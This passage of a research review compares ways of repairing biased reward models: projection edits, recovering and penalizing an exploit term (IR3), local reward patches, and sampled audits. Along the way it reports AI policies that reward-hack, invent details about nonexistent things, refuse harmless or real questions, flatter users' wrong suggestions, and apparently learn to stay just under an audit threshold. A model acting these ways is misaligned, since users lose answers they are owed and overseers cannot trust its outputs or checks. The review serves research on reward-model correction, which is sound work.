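where p · h measures how much of the direction p is present in h. With α equal to 1, the edit removes that direction completely.

In most current reward models, the last step multiplies h by a fixed set of weights w and adds a constant. The edit then lowers the score by α(w · p)(p · h), where w · p is the reward model's weight on the direction p. If developers repair the reward model so that w · p becomes zero, the edit no longer has any effect, whereas an ordinary penalty of 2 would keep subtracting 2 points. They would need to recalculate p for the new model, but that takes only a few hundred examples.

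The researchers tested the length edit on grade-school mathematics. They measured how often each of five reward models scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, first with a short correct answer and then with a version nearly three times as long.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
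| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The older model favored long answers so strongly that it seemed accurate when the correct answer was long, but it was no better than chance when both answers were short. The newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues believe this overcorrected. If so, the edit is another layer in a cascade, since it corrects a side effect of an earlier correction. Fein and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after curation, so they are inferring the cause. For the Skywork model based on Llama, the improvement was too small to be statistically reliable.

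The edit also reduced a bias against uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers originally lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the edit, it changed accuracy by less than four points for every model. Position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in a list of options, was harder to remove. The edit greatly reduced it in the DeBERTa model but had little effect on it in some of the newer models.

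The method failed to correct sycophancy. The reward models preferred agreement with a user's wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise scored correctly. The edit could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Agreement and correctness appear to share a direction inside the model, so removing one damages the other. The researchers also found that the reward models weakly preferred the writing styles of particular language models, and they classed this as another bias too complex for the method.

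Some of the simpler edits still need tuning. In one test, the researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct and incorrect answers and measured the correlation between the reward model's preferred label and the answer's correctness. Removing the confidence direction completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removing it at half strength left the second model's correlation unchanged, so for a bias like this, the result still depends on α, the removal strength.

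The edits had little effect on general accuracy. Combining them lowered the average score on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers did not train a policy on an edited reward model. In the tests described earlier, four reward models selected better responses after the length edit and a fifth selected worse ones, so developers would need to check the effect on each new model.

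### Dropping or penalizing a recovered term

Developers sometimes cannot tell which part of the reward taught a model a bad habit. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover the reward from the model's behavior. They collect responses to the same prompts from the model before and after reinforcement learning, then train a network to pick out the trained model's response from a group that includes four from the original model.

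To do this well, the network has to learn the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. For the optimal policy, the logarithm of that ratio is the reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. In tests with known reward models, the recovered reward had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real one.

The researchers next use a sparse autoencoder to split the recovered reward into features. They compare each feature's usual contribution with its contribution on 100 to 500 known examples of reward hacking. If a feature raises the reward on those examples by much more than usual, they assign it to an exploit term. The remaining features form a clean term.

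They then tried four ways to repair the trained model. The first trained it on the clean term alone, and the second subtracted the exploit term as a penalty. The third limited the exploit term and adjusted the penalty automatically to enforce that limit. The fourth, which needed the fewest resources, fine-tuned the model on its own best responses after filtering out those with a high exploit score. The first two result columns in the table come from an experiment with a known gold reward, and the last comes from a separate test of overcautious models.

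| Repair | Gold reward | Gap between proxy and gold reward | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Drop the exploit term | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Penalize it | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Limit it | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |
| Fine-tune on clean responses | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% |

Dropping the term seems like the better repair, because it removes the dependence and leaves no penalty to tune. Yet penalizing it worked better. The KL penalty offers a likely explanation. All the repairs that use reinforcement learning start from the trained model and penalize movement away from it. At the optimum, that model's probabilities are proportional to

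π₀ · exp(clean + exploit),

with both terms measured in units of the original β. If the repair stage trains only on the clean term, with a KL weight of γ, its optimum is proportional to

π₀ · exp(clean + exploit + clean/γ).

The exploit term remains at full strength, just as the verbal tic persisted after its reward was deleted. Subtracting the exploit term with weight η changes its contribution to the exponent to (1 − η/γ) · exploit, which is zero when η equals γ. The penalty undoes what earlier training left in the weights, and its correct size depends on the KL weight of the repair stage. The gap still fell by two thirds when the researchers dropped the exploit term. This is consistent with the formula if responses that score well on the clean term tend to contain fewer exploits.

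Developers could instead go back to the original model and train it on the clean term alone. This would remove the exploit from both the reward and the reference model, but they would have to repeat the whole reinforcement-learning stage.

With the automatic limit, nobody has to find the right penalty weight by hand, because the penalty grows when the exploit term exceeds the limit and shrinks when the term falls below it. But someone still has to choose the limit, and the split between the two terms applies only to the model it came from. The method also works only after training, and developers need examples of the hacking they want to remove.

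### Local patches

A smaller change is to lower the reward only where someone has found a problem. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on simulated robots. Their reward model learns from demonstrations and gives a high reward to situations that resemble them. It can, for example, mistakenly reward a robot for standing in an unusual pose when it should be walking.

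When a checking program finds a situation that receives an undeserved reward, the system leaves the underlying reward model unchanged and adds a patch at the corresponding point in the model's internal representation. The patch subtracts the most reward at that point and less for situations that differ more from it. Before accepting a patch, the system checks that it does not lower the reward for a protected set of demonstrations. Reward penalties for language models rarely have such a safeguard.

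In the main test, the patched reward gave a higher average return than the unpatched one in four of five simulated environments. The largest increase was for a four-legged robot, from 3,974 to 4,816, although results varied widely between the five runs. The researchers also used patches to add rules that the demonstrations did not contain, such as keeping away from other robots. Enforcing this rule reduced collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot.

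Patches worked less well when a rule conflicted with the task. In one environment, the robot could earn rewards for moving forward while breaking limits on its speed and tilt. Patches reduced violations only from 88.4% to 80.2%. Penalties based on rule checks at every step brought violations below 2%, but the robot's return fell from 2.89 to 1.72 with a graded penalty and to 0.20 with a strict one.

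Patches tie the corrections more closely to the reward model than an ordinary penalty would. Each patch is a point in the model's internal representation, so retraining the model would change what every point means. Four rules alone took 972 patches. The system records where each patch came from, which would help a team rebuild them for a new model. No one appears to have tested such a rebuild, and the method has not yet been applied to language models, where similarly worded texts can differ greatly in quality.

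### Sampled checks by a stronger evaluator

All the methods so far except general retraining require someone to identify the bad behavior. Wang and colleagues' audit study shows why this can be hard. They trained a Qwen and a Llama reward model on pairs from the same dataset and matched their accuracy on held-out pairs at 79.8%. Neither model could distinguish true answers from false ones. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, while the Llama model favored answers that showed signs of diligence, such as lists of places to look for an answer.

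After training, the researchers asked the policies about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that did not exist. Policies trained on the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of their answers. Policies trained on the Llama reward model did so in 17% to 30%, but they also stopped answering many real questions. The share of ordinary factual questions they left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% for one policy and from 21% to 98% for the other. A penalty on invented details would have helped with the Qwen reward model, but it would have missed the main problem with the Llama reward model, which was that its policies left real questions unanswered.

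An audit does not need a description of the behavior. During training, the researchers audited randomly chosen responses by replacing their usual reward with the gold reward. If the usual reward exceeded the gold reward by more than a set tolerance, they also subtracted a penalty for each point of the excess.

The closing-summary example shows how this adjusts to the error. Suppose the flawed reward model adds 2 points for a summary, the gold reward adds nothing, and the tolerance is zero. Developers audit 5% of responses and charge a fine of 20 for each excess point. On average, a summary then changes the reward by

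0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 × 2 = −0.1,

so the audits almost exactly cancel the error. If the developers improve the reward model until it adds only 1 point, the average becomes −0.05, and if they repair it completely, zero. Nobody has to change the fine, as they would a fixed penalty.

The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 600 steps. They tested audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, setting the fine so that the audit rate times the fine was always 1. Because the audits added the gold reward to training, the researchers used two models from a different family, Gemma 4, to compare the final responses with those from before reinforcement learning.

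| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No correction | 66.6% |
| Audit 2%, fine of 50 | 67.2% |
| Audit 5%, no fine | 68.0% |
| Audit 5%, fine of 20 | about 71% |
| Audit 20%, fine of 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted audits, fine of 20 | 73.1% |
| Length penalty | 60.4% |
| Lower score of two reward models | 61.4% |

Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones, although the average fine for a given excess was the same. The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). This is probably partly because rare fines make training erratic. The lowest advantage was −28.7 with 2% audits and −7.5 with 20% audits, so a few fined responses could dominate an update. Most of the benefit was reached with 5% audits. Increasing the rate to 20% required four times as many checks and raised the win rate by less than one more percentage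 point.

Targeted audits checked a response when the main reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model did. They produced the highest win rate, but their lead over random 5% audits was uncertain (2.3 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 5.3). The researchers set the threshold to select 5% of responses, but the share audited rose to 8.2% as the policy changed. Per thousand checks, random audits were just as effective.

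A policy can also learn to stay just below a fixed threshold. With targeted audits, 3.7% more responses than expected fell just below it, compared with 0.1% when the audits were random. The interval for the difference just includes zero, so this is only weak evidence of evasion. Targeting makes the audits depend more on the threshold and the second reward model, and both may need adjusting as the policy changes.

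The length penalty did worse than no correction. The researchers chose its size in 150-step trials, where it kept responses at about 230 tokens, close to the original 240. By the end of the 600-step run, responses had shrunk to 152 tokens. A penalty that was the right size early in training was too strong later, even though neither the penalty nor the reward model had changed. The researchers tested only one penalty size in the full runs, so a weaker one might have done better.

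Audits make the outcome depend instead on the gold reward, which here came from the same two Skywork models as in the forecasting experiments. Fein and colleagues tested both models and found that the accuracy of each fell by more than 20 percentage points when correct answers included an expression of uncertainty. Audits based on these models could therefore teach a policy to sound overconfident. The Gemma judges agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of test pairs, which is reassuring about its general quality, but the judges could share its bias against expressed uncertainty.

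Audits also take a lot of time when the stronger evaluator is a person. Each 600-step run produced 307,200 responses, so a 5% audit rate required 15,360 checks. If each check took an expert five minutes, a single run would need 1,280 hours.
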